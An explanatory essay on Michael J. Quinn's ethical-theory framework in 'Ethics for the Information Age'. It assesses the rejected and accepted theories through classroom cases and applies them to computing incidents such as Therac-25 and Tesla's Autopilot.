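# Michael J. Quinn's Ethical-Theory Framework for Computing and AI Cases

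## What is Quinn's framework, and which theories does it reject?

*Ethics for the Information Age*, a computer ethics textbook by the computer scientist Michael J. Quinn, teaches readers to judge cases about technology using general ethical theories. Of the nine theories in its second chapter, Quinn calls five workable and rejects four. Quinn was a professor at the University of New Hampshire and Oregon State University for 24 years and became known for his work in parallel computing, which splits one computation across many processors. He turned to computer ethics in the early 2000s and became dean of the College of Science and Engineering at Seattle University in 2007, according to Pearson's author note for the book's eighth edition (2020).

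Quinn's book was first published in 2005, and the latest edition, the ninth (2024), adds material on generative AI. Pearson aims the book at college students of any level who have some experience with computers and the Internet, and its summary for a 2020 printing mentions courses in computer science, business and philosophy departments. The book is an introduction. Gao, in a *Book Review* of the fifth edition, recommended it warmly but thought it a little "light" for readers who want to study ethics in depth.

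Much of the publicly available material on chapter 2 comes from lecture slides that Pearson supplies and instructors adapt, so it mixes Quinn's points with other people's. Karnick and Hall's DigiPen lecture, *Introduction to Ethics*, follows the seventh edition. The University of British Columbia's *Introduction to Ethics* adapts slides from 2011, and Florida State University's *Ethics* draws on the second edition and a rival textbook. Where these courses agree almost word for word, the point is very probably Quinn's. The colourful examples mostly differ from course to course and probably belong to the instructors.

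### The test of a workable theory

The chapter begins with communities, which forbid some acts, require others and penalize people who do not conform. People accept these restrictions because they value the security, trade and friendship of community life more. Karnick and Hall define morality as a society's rules about what people should and should not do, and ethics as the philosophical study of those rules and of how individuals act under them. Without this distinction, nobody could ask whether a society's rules are good. The University of British Columbia course gives another reason to include ethics in a technical degree, which is that there may be no common wisdom about the new kinds of situations that technology creates.

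The University of Minnesota Duluth's *What Is Ethics?* quotes the fifth edition, where Quinn calls ethics "the rational, systematic study of conduct that can cause benefit or harm" to others. Because ethics rests on reason, people owe an explanation of their opinions, and when two people disagree, a third can compare their facts and reasoning. Quinn limits ethics to voluntary moral choices because there is reasoning to examine only when someone has decided that they ought to do one thing rather than another. A driver who swerves by reflex to miss a pedestrian and hits somebody else made no such decision. Karnick and Hall add that a driver who had been drinking, or had left their glasses at home, did make one earlier. The University of Minnesota Duluth instructor asks how far an act is involuntary if it depends on how well we prepared. This question comes up often in computing, since programmers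 rarely create faults on purpose but do decide how much to test.

Nearly everyone wants life, happiness, security and the ability to accomplish goals, which Quinn calls core values. He then contrasts the selfish point of view, in which a person considers only themselves and their own core values, with the ethical point of view, in which they also respect other people and their core values.

The test of a theory comes in two versions. In Karnick and Hall's wording, a theory is workable if its proponents can use it to examine moral problems, reach conclusions, and defend those conclusions before a sceptical but open-minded audience. In *Workable Ethical Theories*, a later lecture in the same course, Hall instead requires a theory to have objective moral principles that are based on the ethical point of view and reached by logical reasoning from facts and commonly held values.

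Each rejected theory fails a different requirement. Relativism fails the first, objectivity, because it treats morality as a human invention, whereas Hall uses "objective" to mean that morality exists outside the human mind. Divine command theory, the view that an act is right because God wills it, meets the first requirement because God's will does not depend on anybody's opinion. It fails the second because its principles come from revelation and are meant to be obeyed. Ethical egoism, the view that each person ought to do only what serves their own long-term interest, offers one principle for everybody and supports it with argument, but it lacks regard for others.

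Quinn accepts social contract theory, under which morality is the set of rules that rational people would agree to for mutual benefit. Hall classes the theory as objectivist on the ground that people discover these rules by reasoning, but the classification is not clear-cut, because an agreement also looks much like a human invention.

Passing the test can't show that a theory is true, because the five theories that pass contradict one another. An act utilitarian, who judges each action by its net effect on happiness, will approve a lie that does more good than harm, but a Kantian, who follows only rules that everyone could follow, will not. At most one of them is right about the lie, yet both theories are workable. "Workable" must therefore mean something less than "true", and some instructors say so. The University of British Columbia lecture defines a workable theory as one whose explanations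 "aim to be persuasive", and the Florida State University notes criticize cultural relativism "as a tool for persuading" a diverse audience.

Asking no more than this is defensible. An engineer who has to justify a design to colleagues, customers and a regulator needs reasons that they can weigh without sharing the engineer's religion or upbringing. John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), made a similar demand of the reasons citizens give one another on basic political questions. But the result of such a test depends on the audience. People who share a faith may well find scripture more persuasive than Kant. Several of Quinn's objections also go further than the test requires. If they succeeded, they would show that a rejected theory is false, so they need separate treatment from objections that a theory fails to persuade.

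### Relativism

Karnick and Hall give their students a scenario about Alexis, a gifted pupil from a poor family who needs a scholarship. Alexis's school has few computers, and there is always a queue for them, so Alexis goes to the library of a private college, gets a login and password by looking over a student's shoulder, and uses the computers several times a week. Alexis earns straight As and wins a full scholarship. Did Alexis do anything wrong? Under subjective relativism, where each person decides right and wrong for themselves, Alexis may say no, the college's system administrator may say yes, and both are correct, so there is nothing to discuss.

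The case for subjective relativism is that intelligent, well-meaning people disagree about moral questions, and that their debates are unpleasant and go nowhere. Karnick and Hall cite more than forty years of argument over abortion in the United States. Against it they make four points, and the other courses make them too:

- It blurs the line between doing what you think is right and doing what you want.
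- It draws no moral distinction between the actions of different people. Karnick and Hall's pair is Adolf Hitler and Florence Nightingale.
- It is not the same thing as tolerance, because a relativist has to accept another person's decision to be intolerant.
- It allows people to decide without giving reasons.

Cultural relativism ties right and wrong to a society's actual moral guidelines. Its defenders argue that different circumstances call for different rules, and that it is arrogant for one society to judge another. Quinn's main reply is that even if two societies hold different moral views, it doesn't follow that they should. The slides also describe a "many/any fallacy," which is to infer that any practice is acceptable because many are. Societies do share some core values, such as care for children. The remaining objections are practical. The theory does not explain how a newcomer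 can find out what the guidelines are, or what people should do where there are none. It also cannot explain how guidelines change, and it provides no way to resolve conflicts between cultures.

The last of these is serious for a book about the Internet. In another of Karnick and Hall's scenarios, an American anti-spam group blacklists Internet providers in an East Asian country. The blacklist cuts spam to American users by 25 percent, but it also stops tens of thousands of innocent people from emailing friends and business associates in the United States. A cultural relativist could report only what each society thinks of the blacklisting.

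Philosophers have defended better versions of relativism. Gilbert Harman's "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975) concerns only moral judgements that a particular person ought to do something or that it was wrong of them to do something. Harman argues that these judgements presuppose that the person has a reason to act accordingly. Such reasons come from an implicit agreement in which each member of a group intends to follow certain rules on the understanding that the others will too. Someone wholly outside the agreement may lack the reason, and then "you ought not to" does not properly apply to them. Harman does not have to treat Hitler and Nightingale alike. On his view, we may call Hitler evil and fight him, though it sounds oddly weak to say that he ought not to have done what he did.

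Harman also offers evidence for the agreement. Most people think the duty not to harm others is much stricter than the duty to help them. We would expect this if morality came out of bargaining between people of unequal wealth and strength, because everybody gains from a rule against harm, while the rich and strong would lose from a strong rule of mutual aid. David Wong's *Natural Moralities* (2006) avoids the many/any fallacy. Wong holds that more than one morality can be true, but that any adequate one must enable people to cooperate, which rules many out.

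These replies answer the charge that relativism is absurd, but they do little for it as a method of persuasion, since Harman accepts that there may be no moral reasons to offer an audience that does not share the agreement. Still, his view is close to a theory on Quinn's approved list. Both treat morality as a set of rules that people accept on condition that others do, but Harman bases it on an agreement people have actually made, while the other theory bases it on one that rational people would make. "Not workable" is a fair verdict on "what's right for you may not be right for me", but a harsh one on Harman's view.

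### Divine command theory

According to the slides, believers owe obedience to their Creator, who is all-good, all-knowing and the ultimate authority. The objections to this divine command theory are that holy books disagree, that modern societies are multicultural and partly secular, that scripture does not address some modern problems (Karnick and Hall mention the Internet), and that the theory rests on obedience rather than reason. The University of Minnesota Duluth's *Ethical Systems* summarizes these objections by saying that the theory reduces moral discussion to deciding "Which God?"

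The objections so far concern whether a believer can persuade a mixed audience. A further objection challenges the claim that God's commands make acts right. Karnick and Hall call it a fallacy to equate God with the good, and they cite the question Socrates asks in Plato's *Euthyphro*: is something good because God commands it, or does God command it because it is good? If it is good because God commands it, then cruelty would have been good had God commanded it, and praising God's goodness amounts to little more than saying that God does as God wills. If God commands it because it is good, then the standard of goodness is independent of God, and God's commands don't explain what makes acts right.

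Robert Adams developed the best-known answer between "A Modified Divine Command Theory of Ethical Wrongness" (1973) and *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999). It separates the good from the obligatory. God is the standard of goodness, and other things are good in so far as they resemble God. God's commands create only obligation. Wrongness is the property of being contrary to the commands of a loving God, and these commands are not arbitrary, because a loving God would not command cruelty for its own sake. Adams compares the claim to the discovery that water is H₂O. People used the word "water" competently before they knew any chemistry, and an atheist can likewise recognise wrong acts, and argue about them, without believing in what makes them wrong.

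A critic can reply that a loving God forbids cruelty because it hurts people, and that this reason would make cruelty wrong without any command. Adams can answer that the hurt makes cruelty bad, but that badness alone does not create an obligation, which requires someone entitled to demand that we refrain. The dispute is now about whether a command adds anything to the step from badness to obligation.

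Adams's version also weakens the charge of blind obedience. Adams thinks that a person who seems to hear God order the sacrifice of a child should doubt that the order comes from God, so moral judgement can check claims to revelation. Yet citing God's command cannot convince an atheist that an act is wrong. Karnick and Hall write that the theory is not workable "for our purposes", which is about as strong a claim as the arguments support.

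### Ethical egoism

The slides list four arguments for egoism. It is practical because people are already inclined to pursue their own interest. It lets others look after themselves, which builds independence. It can benefit the community, as when a successful entrepreneur creates jobs. Finally, other moral principles are rooted in self-interest.

Quinn's replies vary in strength. He is right that an easy moral philosophy may not be the best one, but this settles little. He uses addicts to show that people often act against their long-term interest, but this is evidence against psychological egoism, the claim that people *do* pursue their own interest. The University of British Columbia's *A focus on unworkable ethical theories* rightly distinguishes that claim from the claim that they *ought* to. Quinn also objects that people who take account of others lead happier lives, but an egoist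 could accept this as good advice. The case of the drowning stranger is a stronger objection. Most people think that someone who attempts a rescue only because they expect some long-term benefit has missed the point, even if the stranger survives.

The slides' last objection is that egoism "by definition" does not respect the ethical point of view. That is true, but it gives an egoist no reason to take up that point of view. Henry Sidgwick, himself a utilitarian, took this problem very seriously in *The Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874). He held that the distinction between one person and another is real, and so each of us has a concern with our own life that we do not have with other people's. He never found an argument that would compel a consistent egoist to give this up. Sidgwick's point is also a reply to the University of British Columbia instructor, who calls egoism a form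 of bigotry and asks what makes my interests more important than yours. Egoists can put their own interests first because those interests are theirs, without claiming that they are more important than anyone else's.

The requirement of persuasiveness gives a stronger reason to reject egoism than the definition does. If Alexis defends using the borrowed password by saying that it served Alexis's own interests, the college has no reason to accept that defense, especially if its staff are egoists too.

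### How virtue ethics joined the list

Quinn's list of theories has changed across editions. The Florida State University notes, which cite the second edition (2006), cover seven theories and include neither egoism nor virtue ethics, though the notes may leave some theories out. Chapter 2 of the fifth edition (2012) has eight. Virtue ethics, the theory that a right action is what a person of good character would do in the circumstances, appears only in chapter 9 of that edition, as part of an analysis of the software engineers' code of ethics. By the seventh edition (2016) it has its own section in chapter 2, so Quinn moved it there in either the sixth edition (2015) or the seventh. Pearson describes the eighth edition as covering nine theories.

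Pearson's description does not explain the change. Hall's slides give a possible reason, criticizing the theories already on the list (Kantianism, utilitarianism and social contract theory) for ignoring moral education, moral wisdom, family and social relationships, and the role of emotions. Hall also acknowledges that reasonable people may disagree about which traits human beings need in order to flourish, and that virtue ethics is "not as powerful" as the theories that identify universal moral truths. If Quinn had applied the first requirement, objective principles, as strictly to virtue ethics as he does to relativism, he might have left virtue ethics in chapter 9.

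## How do the five accepted theories judge a case?

A Kantian judges a case by the rule the person acted on, and a utilitarian judges it by the consequences. A social contract theorist asks who has which rights, and a virtue ethicist asks about character and relationships. Hall tells students not to argue with a theory while they are applying it, and gives the example of a theory that a video game is good only if you can play as Mario. Under that theory, you can dispute whether a game has a playable Mario, but how much you liked the game is irrelevant. This is sensible advice for learning a procedure. But each of Quinn's five procedures has a step that the theory doesn't settle, such as how to word a rule or which consequences to count, and the verdict often depends on that step.

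### Kantianism

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) held that only a good will, the desire to do the right thing, is good without qualification. Courage and intelligence don't qualify because, as Hall points out, people can also use them to plan a heist. Kant judges an act by the rule behind it, which must satisfy the categorical imperative, a command that holds whatever a person wants. Quinn gives two versions of the imperative.

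The universal-law version tells us to act only from rules that we can also will to be universal moral laws. Quinn illustrates it with a person in dire straits who makes a promise and intends to break it:

1. The person's rule is that I may make promises I intend to break.
2. Made universal, the rule is that everyone may do so.
3. In that world nobody would believe a promise.
4. The person needs this promise to be believed, so they cannot will the universal rule, and the false promise is wrong.

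A world without credible promises would also be unpleasant, but that plays no part in the argument.

Carla is a single mother who works full time and takes two evening courses. She has earned an A on all her work in a demanding history class, but she runs out of time for the last report, so she buys one and submits it as her own. Her rule is that you may claim credit for work someone else did. If everyone followed it, reports would no longer show what students know, and professors would stop giving credit for them. The rule is self-defeating, so Carla acted wrongly.

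Under the means-and-ends version, we must treat people, ourselves included, as ends and never only as means. In one of Quinn's examples, a manager is hiring technicians from out of state for a semiconductor plant that will close within a year. The manager has to tell them about the closure, because hiding it would use them only as a means of making chips. Carla's action is wrong under this version too, because she deceived her professor in order to pass.

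The publisher's slides call this version easier to work with, but Kevin Leyton-Brown, who taught the computer ethics course at the University of British Columbia, calls it "unworkable". In the lecture *Workable Ethical Theories I*, he writes that it "depends critically on the 'only'" and warns that it is very easy to misuse. An earlier version of the lecture just told students to watch out for that word.

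The objection is strong because honest students also use their professors to get grades. The verdict on Carla therefore depends entirely on whether she used hers *only* as a means, and that test is easy to misapply. In the slides, Hall tells students to find a violation if anyone benefited at other people's expense. By that standard, winning a scholarship that another applicant wanted would be wrong.

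A Kantian can reply by defining "only." The University of Minnesota Duluth instructor suggests that when we enlist others for our own ends, we should be honest with them and not coerce them. Tsou and Padgett Walsh, in *Ethical Theory and Technology*, connect this to consent, since lying and coercion deny the other person the chance to consent. Carla's professor agreed to grade students' own work, not a purchased report. This reply works well for Carla and the technicians, but it helps less when nobody is lied to or coerced.

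Kantianism's most serious weakness is its rigidity. Kant distinguished perfect duties, such as telling the truth, which we must always fulfil, from imperfect duties, such as helping others, which we must fulfil in general but not on every occasion. A perfect duty overrides an imperfect one, so a person may not steal food even for starving children. According to the slides, a conflict between two perfect duties has no solution. The British philosopher W. D. Ross thought that rules without exceptions oversimplify moral life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), Ross held that we may lie to a would-be murderer who asks where our friend is, which Kant denied.

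Tsou and Padgett Walsh report that Kantians usually reply by wording the rule more precisely, so that it includes the morally relevant details. "I may lie to stop a murder" is a better rule than "I may lie". But the same move could help Carla. Suppose her rule is that a single mother with straight As may buy one report in her last semester. So few students would qualify that reports would stay credible, and the contradiction would disappear. A Kantian will say these details are not morally relevant, and most of us would agree, but then we have to decide what is relevant before we can run the test.

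### Act utilitarianism

Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill judged actions by the principle of utility, which holds that an action is right to the extent that it increases the total happiness of the affected parties and wrong to the extent that it decreases it. Intentions do not count. An act utilitarian lists everyone the action affects, estimates how much happier or unhappier it makes each of them, and adds up the results. In Hall's slides, an action is good if the sum is above zero, but the right action is the one with the highest sum. The second standard is stricter because a good action may not be the best one available.

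In Quinn's example, a state may replace a curvy stretch of highway with one a mile shorter. The state would spend $20 million compensating the owners of 150 houses and $10 million on construction, and the project would destroy wildlife habitat worth $1 million, for a total cost of $31 million. Drivers would save $39 million in automobile costs. The benefits exceed the costs by $8 million, so building the highway is a good action.

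That margin, about $53,000 per house, is small given what the calculation leaves out. If the average household's loss of its home and neighbors exceeds its compensation by more than that, the verdict reverses. A faster road also tends to attract more traffic, which would reduce the savings. In *General Introduction to Ethics*, course notes based on the second edition, Siegfried lists this as the theory's first weakness, because it is not clear where to draw the line on which effects to count, and where we draw it can change the result. Hall notes that the American interstate program that began in 1956 displaced 475,000 households, and that planners sometimes deliberately routed roads through communities of color.

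A more detailed calculation does not necessarily help. Bentham listed seven things to consider about a pleasure or pain: its intensity, duration, certainty, nearness, tendency to produce more of the same, purity, and the number of people it reaches. Hall scores the highway on all seven and gets a total of 13.69. But Hall adds certainty as a separate item, when a probability should multiply the other values, and it isn't clear what 13.69 measures. Hall concedes that people can manipulate the result by choosing convenient values.

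An act utilitarian can answer all of this by calculating the consequences more carefully. The objection about promises is harder to answer because it assumes the calculation is already complete. Ross (1930) raises it in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*. Suppose keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B, and everything else is equal. An act utilitarian has to break the promise, but Ross thought only a much larger difference would justify doing so.

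The natural reply is that everything else is never equal, because breaking the promise hurts A's feelings. If that harm amounts to N units, breaking the promise yields 1,001 − N, which is less than 1,000 when N is more than one. Quinn's answer, quoted in the University of British Columbia's *Utilitarianism*, is to change the example so that B receives 1,001 + N units. Subtracting N for the hurt feelings then leaves 1,001 units for breaking the promise and 1,000 for keeping it.

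Ross had already answered a broader version of the reply, in which keeping a promise strengthens people's trust in one another (a gain of x) and breaking it weakens that trust (a loss of y). The totals are then 1,000 + x for keeping the promise and 1,001 − y for breaking it. Now suppose the good done to B is 1,000 + x + y + z. After we subtract y, breaking the promise produces 1,000 + x + z, which is better by z, however small z is. Whatever harm the utilitarian counts against breaking the promise, a slightly larger benefit could outweigh it, and the utilitarian would then recommend breaking the promise for that small gain.

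Leyton-Brown's slides question whether this is a problem, and it is less of one than Quinn suggests. If hurt feelings count for 500 units, breaking the promise is right only if B gains at least 1,501, and many people would be willing to break it for that much. Counting side effects therefore means that, in practice, the theory doesn't allow promises to be broken lightly, but it cannot explain why the promise itself should matter. Ross imagines two men dying together, alone, where one has made the other a promise and nobody else's trust is at stake. Most of us think the promise still binds. A utilitarian could say that keeping promises is good in itself, a view that Skelton (2011), in *ROSS, William David (1877-1971)*, attributes to Oliver Johnson. Quinn's act utilitarian can't say this, because only happiness counts in Quinn's version.

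### Rule utilitarianism

Rule utilitarians apply the principle of utility to rules instead of single acts. They hold that we ought to adopt the rules that would most increase total happiness if everyone followed them. To judge an act, they state the rule behind it, imagine everyone following that rule, and compare the benefits with the harms.

Quinn uses the example of Nachi, a helpful computer worm. In August 2003 the Blaster worm infected Windows computers through a security hole. Nachi soon used the same hole to enter vulnerable machines, delete Blaster, download Microsoft's patch and look for more machines to fix. The proposed rule is that anyone who can write such a worm should release it. This would benefit people who neglect their updates, but every harmful worm would prompt many amateurs to release worms to remove it. Some of these would be faulty, and they would clog networks and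 create work for system administrators. (Hall mentions that Nachi itself disabled some cash machines.) The harms outweigh the benefits, so releasing Nachi was wrong.

Rule utilitarians can answer Ross's objection with the same reasoning. We are all better off if people keep their promises than if they break them whenever doing so would produce one more unit of good, so the rule utilitarian keeps the promise to A. Judging rules also reduces the problem of moral luck, in which bad luck makes an act wrong. If you send flowers to an aunt in hospital and they cause an allergic reaction, an act utilitarian has to say that you did the wrong thing, but a rule utilitarian can say that sending flowers to sick relatives is a good rule.

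One objection to rule utilitarianism is that it requires people to follow a good rule even when breaking it would clearly do more good. In the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's version, described by Tsou and Padgett Walsh, you have promised a dying acquaintance to give their money to an unsavory institution, but a charity would put it to much better use. Smart thought it would be irrational to keep the promise just because the rule is usually a good one. Tsou and Padgett Walsh suggest that the two kinds of utilitarianism need not compete, because we can judge particular acts by the act version and laws and policies by the rule version. This fits the highway and worm cases, but a rule utilitarian who accepts it gives up the answer to Ross, since breaking a promise to A is a particular act. The better reply to Smart is that people can rely on one another only if they keep promises without recalculating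 the consequences each time.

Neither version of utilitarianism deals with unjust distribution. One policy might give each of 100 people 10 units of happiness, 1,000 in all. Another might give 90 of them 12 units each and take 5 from each of the other ten, for a total of 1,030. A utilitarian has to prefer the second, even if the ten did nothing to deserve their loss. According to the slides, the principle of utility does not mean "the greatest good of the greatest number", because that would also require a principle of justice, and the two principles could conflict.

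Utilitarians usually reply that in practice equality tends to produce more happiness, since an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. That is often true, but it makes fairness depend on which outcome has the higher total. In the highway case, where drivers get the savings and 150 households have to move, the unequal outcome produces the higher total.

### Social contract theory

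Thomas Hobbes argued that life would be miserable without rules and a government able to enforce them, and that we therefore implicitly accept a social contract. Jean-Jacques Rousseau added that a community has good reason not to make bad rules if nobody is above them. Social contract theory defines morality as the rules that rational people would accept for mutual benefit if others do too, a definition Quinn takes from the philosopher James Rachels.

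The theory judges a case by the rights involved. A negative right, such as freedom of expression, requires only that others leave you alone, while a positive right, such as a right to healthcare, obliges them to do something for you. Rights can also be absolute, which means they hold without exception, or limited, which means they may be restricted in some circumstances. Negative rights tend to be closer to absolute than positive rights.

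To say which rights and inequalities are fair, Quinn turns to two principles of justice from John Rawls:

- Everyone is entitled to a "fully adequate" set of basic rights and liberties, provided that all others can have the same set.
- Inequalities of wealth or status are acceptable only if everybody has a fair chance to reach the positions that carry them, and only if they do the most good for the people who are worst off. This last condition is the difference principle.

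Rawls argued that rational people would choose these principles behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing their own race, sex, wealth or abilities. Under the difference principle, an income tax that takes a larger share from the rich can be fairer than a flat tax because the unequal treatment benefits the people who have least.

Bill owns a chain of DVD stores. He uses customers' purchases and rentals to work out who has a pet or a baby, and he sells these profiles to direct marketing firms. Some customers like the extra catalogs and others resent the junk mail. A contract theorist identifies the parties and asks what rights each has. If Bill and the customer have equal rights to information about a sale, Bill did nothing wrong. If customers have a right to expect confidentiality, Bill should have asked permission.

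This verdict is disappointing because everything depends on the "if". The University of British Columbia's *Social Contract Theory* turns it into an exercise in which students try to write one set of rules with a right to privacy and another without, then vote on whether each can be justified. Leyton-Brown jokes there that on Rachels's definition "every Nash equilibrium is morally right". A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behavior. The joke is a little unfair to Rachels, because shepherds who overgraze a common pasture may be in such an equilibrium, but it isn't to their mutual benefit. Leyton-Brown is right, though, that more than one set of rules could pass.

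Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, you would not know whether you would be Bill, a customer who likes catalogs or one who hates them, so you would probably want Bill to ask first. Customers who want catalogs can say yes, and Bill loses only the sales that people object to. Rawls designed his principles for a society's basic institutions, but the reasoning applies reasonably well to a shopkeeper.

Social contract theory is harder to apply when important rights conflict because, like Kantianism, it does not explain how to trade one off against another. Critics also object that nobody signed the contract. Defenders usually answer that the agreement is hypothetical and tests whether a rule is fair to everyone. That answer does not help people who cannot keep the agreement, such as Hall's example of a drug addict who steals. It may be unjust to treat such a person like someone who chose to break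 the rules, and in practice the two are hard to tell apart.

### Virtue ethics

Virtue ethics goes back to Aristotle, who thought happiness comes from living virtuously. Quinn defines the virtues as the character traits people need in order to flourish and be truly happy. People acquire virtues by practice, as someone becomes honest by repeatedly telling the truth. A virtue often lies between two vices, as courage lies between cowardice and rashness. To judge a case, we ask which virtues are relevant and what someone with all of them would do.

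Hall gives the case of Josh and Matt, computer science students from the same small town, about 200 miles from their university. Matt has for years driven them both home for the holidays, and Josh has never offered gas money. In their final year they are on the same project team when Matt's father dies. Matt, who used to work hard, now writes code so bad that the team has to rewrite it, and then asks Josh for a good peer review.

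Josh is honest and doesn't want to lie, but he also feels indebted to Matt and sorry for him. He realizes that he took advantage of Matt's generosity, never reached out after the death, and could have spoken to the professor much earlier. Josh decides to tell the professor the truth about Matt's work and about his own failure to respond.

A Kantian, too, would have told Josh not to lie, but the virtue ethicist's answer also covers what Josh owes Matt as a friend and what he should have done months before. It is less clear how Josh knew that honesty should come first. The University of British Columbia's *Virtue Ethics* quotes Quinn's answer that someone with "sufficient moral wisdom" can always determine the right action. Leyton-Brown reasonably comments that it is "not entirely clear" how. It may also seem unfair to blame us for our vices if our upbringing forms our character.

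According to the slides, virtue ethics also cannot guide government policy, because it is about the person who acts and not about the act or its consequences. When the state is deciding whether to build the highway, knowing that an honest and generous official would decide well doesn't tell us what the official would decide. Cordell (2010), in *Virtue Ethics in the Contemporary Social and Political Realm*, also attributes this difficulty to the theory's focus on individuals rather than principles of government, since it defines right action by what a virtuous person would do.

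The claim that virtue ethics cannot guide policy may be too strong. We can ask whether a policy shows callousness or makes it harder for citizens to live well, and teachers evidently expect some answer. Zarkoob (2024), in *Virtue Ethics*, repeats the claim and then asks students to judge the British government's camera surveillance by the theory. But an official choosing between two routes will still need to know about costs and rights, and must use the other theories to consider them.

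### A case on which the theories disagree

Suppose you copy a music CD for a friend who is penniless and bedridden. An act utilitarian would add up the benefits and harms. Your friend gains $15, the value of the CD, and you gain $10 in satisfaction from helping. The harm is $0, because your friend could not have bought the CD and the police will not get involved. The copying is good, since it produces $25 of benefit and no harm. But it may not be *right*, because lending your friend your own CD might do nearly as much good without breaking the law.

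The other arguments favor obeying the law:

- **Kantian:** The rule is that I may break a law I believe to be unjust. If everyone acted on it, they would subvert the law, and I cannot want that while also wanting the law to treat me justly.
- **Rule utilitarian:** If people ignored laws they thought unjust, they would enjoy doing as they pleased. But they would harm others, weaken respect for the law and burden the courts and police, and these harms are greater.
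- **Social contract:** Everyone bears certain burdens in return for the benefits of living under law. We therefore have a prima facie obligation to obey, meaning one that holds unless a stronger moral obligation overrides it.

Course notes from Eastern Michigan University (2007) add that copying a disc "to save a buck or to help out a friend" is no such overriding obligation. Hall's comparison gives no verdict for virtue ethics, presumably because generosity and respect for the law support different choices.

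The Kantian and rule-utilitarian arguments again depend on how the rule is worded. If you have no objection to copyright law, you didn't act on a rule about unjust laws. If your rule is to copy music only for people who could never buy it, musicians would lose very little if everyone followed it. A rule utilitarian can answer that people would be generous in deciding who could never buy it, so the narrow rule would soon become a broad one. That prediction about people's behavior doesn't depend on the $25. If the friend gained $250 instead of $15, the act utilitarian's case would be much stronger, but the other arguments wouldn't change, because they concern what happens when everybody does it or what citizens owe one another.

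## How is the framework applied to automated decisions and AI?

When an automated system hurts somebody, Quinn usually asks who is responsible instead of applying each of the five theories. The theories help more with judging an act than with assigning blame for a harm.

### What the book says about AI

According to Pearson, Quinn's eighth edition covers safety concerns raised by accidents involving self-driving vehicles, and the ninth adds generative AI and ChatGPT. Both editions have the same ten chapters, none about AI. Pearson does not say where the new material appears or whether Quinn applies the five theories to it.

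*Computers and Society* (2025), a University of British Columbia (UBC) course syllabus, assigns nearly all of the ninth edition, with readings for most topics but none for the three closing lectures on AI. In 2024, when UBC used the eighth edition, the AI reading was listed as "TBD". Neither edition seems to have a block of text on AI that a course could assign, though the instructors may simply prefer newer articles.

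In the UBC lecture *Artificial Intelligence*, Zarkoob (2024) tells students that systems trained on biased data will give biased results, that AI can still be less biased than people, and that accuracy and fairness tend to conflict. Zarkoob asks how much accuracy we should give up for fairness but applies no theory to answer this. The lecture credits Leyton-Brown and not Pearson, so it isn't evidence of what Quinn writes about bias.

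The questions about robots are more likely to be Quinn's. In UBC's *Work and Wealth*, which adapts Pearson's slides, students discuss whether it is wrong to build machines that make human labor obsolete, how to keep intelligent robots from evil purposes, and whether we may create self-conscious AI. Older UBC slides contain much the same questions, so the questions predate ChatGPT by years. Again, the slides apply no theory. In one UBC exercise, Zarkoob does apply named theories to AI, but only rejected ones. Students work in groups of four, and each argues from a different one of these theories about whether AI-generated content should receive copyright protection.

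Quinn does apply the accepted theories to ordinary computer errors. Amazon's British site once listed a £275 handheld computer for £7 by mistake, then refused to fill the orders. From a rule utilitarian perspective, Quinn argues that Amazon did nothing wrong, because a duty to honor every mistaken price would raise costs for all customers. From a Kantian perspective, he faults the buyers, who knew the price was an error and tried to profit from it. The theories can judge this case because Amazon and the buyers chose their actions, whereas nobody chose the harm in the accidents below.

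### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) called these the most serious computer-related accidents to date, at least among nonmilitary accidents that had been admitted. An earlier model had hardware interlocks that blocked the beam when the setup was unsafe, but AECL left most of that job to software in the Therac-25.

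In March 1986 a technician in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays instead of electrons and corrected it within seconds. The screen showed the correction, but the software had not fully reset the machine. The treatment stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". The technician was used to harmless stoppages and pressed the key to proceed, which gave the patient a second dose. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged that day, so the technician could not hear or see the patient. AECL told the hospital that the machine could not overdose anybody. A second patient received an overdose in April, and both patients died.

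Quinn (2006), in *On Teaching Computer Ethics within a Computer Science Department*, turns the Tyler accidents into a role-play. Small groups of students take six roles, made up of three defendants (the technician, the hospital administration and the programmer) and a "moral prosecutor" for each. The groups prepare for 15 to 20 minutes and then argue before the class, where other students sometimes act as a jury and divide the moral responsibility among the roles. Role-playing was the most popular activity among Quinn's students.

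AECL has no role of its own, which is a gap. The programmer wrote the faulty code, but the company decided to rely on software for safety and then assured the hospital that an overdose was impossible. The regulator, the US Food and Drug Administration, has no role either. According to slides from Stony Brook University, it declared the machine defective after the fifth accident, and the sixth happened while it was still negotiating changes with AECL. A jury with only three defendants to choose from may put too much blame on the programmer.

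In the textbook, Quinn judges the team that built the machine by a test with two conditions. Under this test, people are responsible for a harm if their actions or inaction caused it and they either intended it or were careless, reckless or negligent. He finds the team responsible because it built the machine and was negligent.

This test includes none of the five theories, but we need one to apply it, because we can't call someone negligent without knowing how much care they owed. A rule utilitarian could say that if every maker of dangerous machines dropped its hardware interlocks, the deaths would far outweigh the savings. A Kantian could object that AECL had no grounds for its assurance, and that the hospital could not make a reasoned decision about treating patients while it believed that assurance.

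### Self-driving cars

Joshua Brown died in Florida in May 2016 when his Tesla, steering itself on Autopilot, drove under a truck turning across the road. In the case study *Questions for Tesla Motors about Autopilot*, Quinn (2016) asks how much moral responsibility Tesla carries for the death. He then asks whether Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to freeways, let drivers set a speed above the limit, or released Autopilot before solving the "hand-off problem".

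The hand-off problem is that a distracted driver needs time to take over. In Ford's tests, drivers usually took 3 to 7 seconds and sometimes 10. Brown's car was traveling at 74 miles per hour, or about 109 feet per second, so it would have covered 330 to 760 feet during a typical hand-off and nearly 1,100 feet during a slow one.

Quinn names no ethical theory in the case. The textbook evidently answers the first question, because Zarkoob (2024), in the slides *Computer Reliability*, asks students whether they agree with "Quinn's assessment" that Tesla was partially responsible. That is a judgement about responsibility, and Zarkoob does not mention a five-theory analysis behind it in the slides. The other three questions suit the theories better because they concern choices Tesla made in advance.

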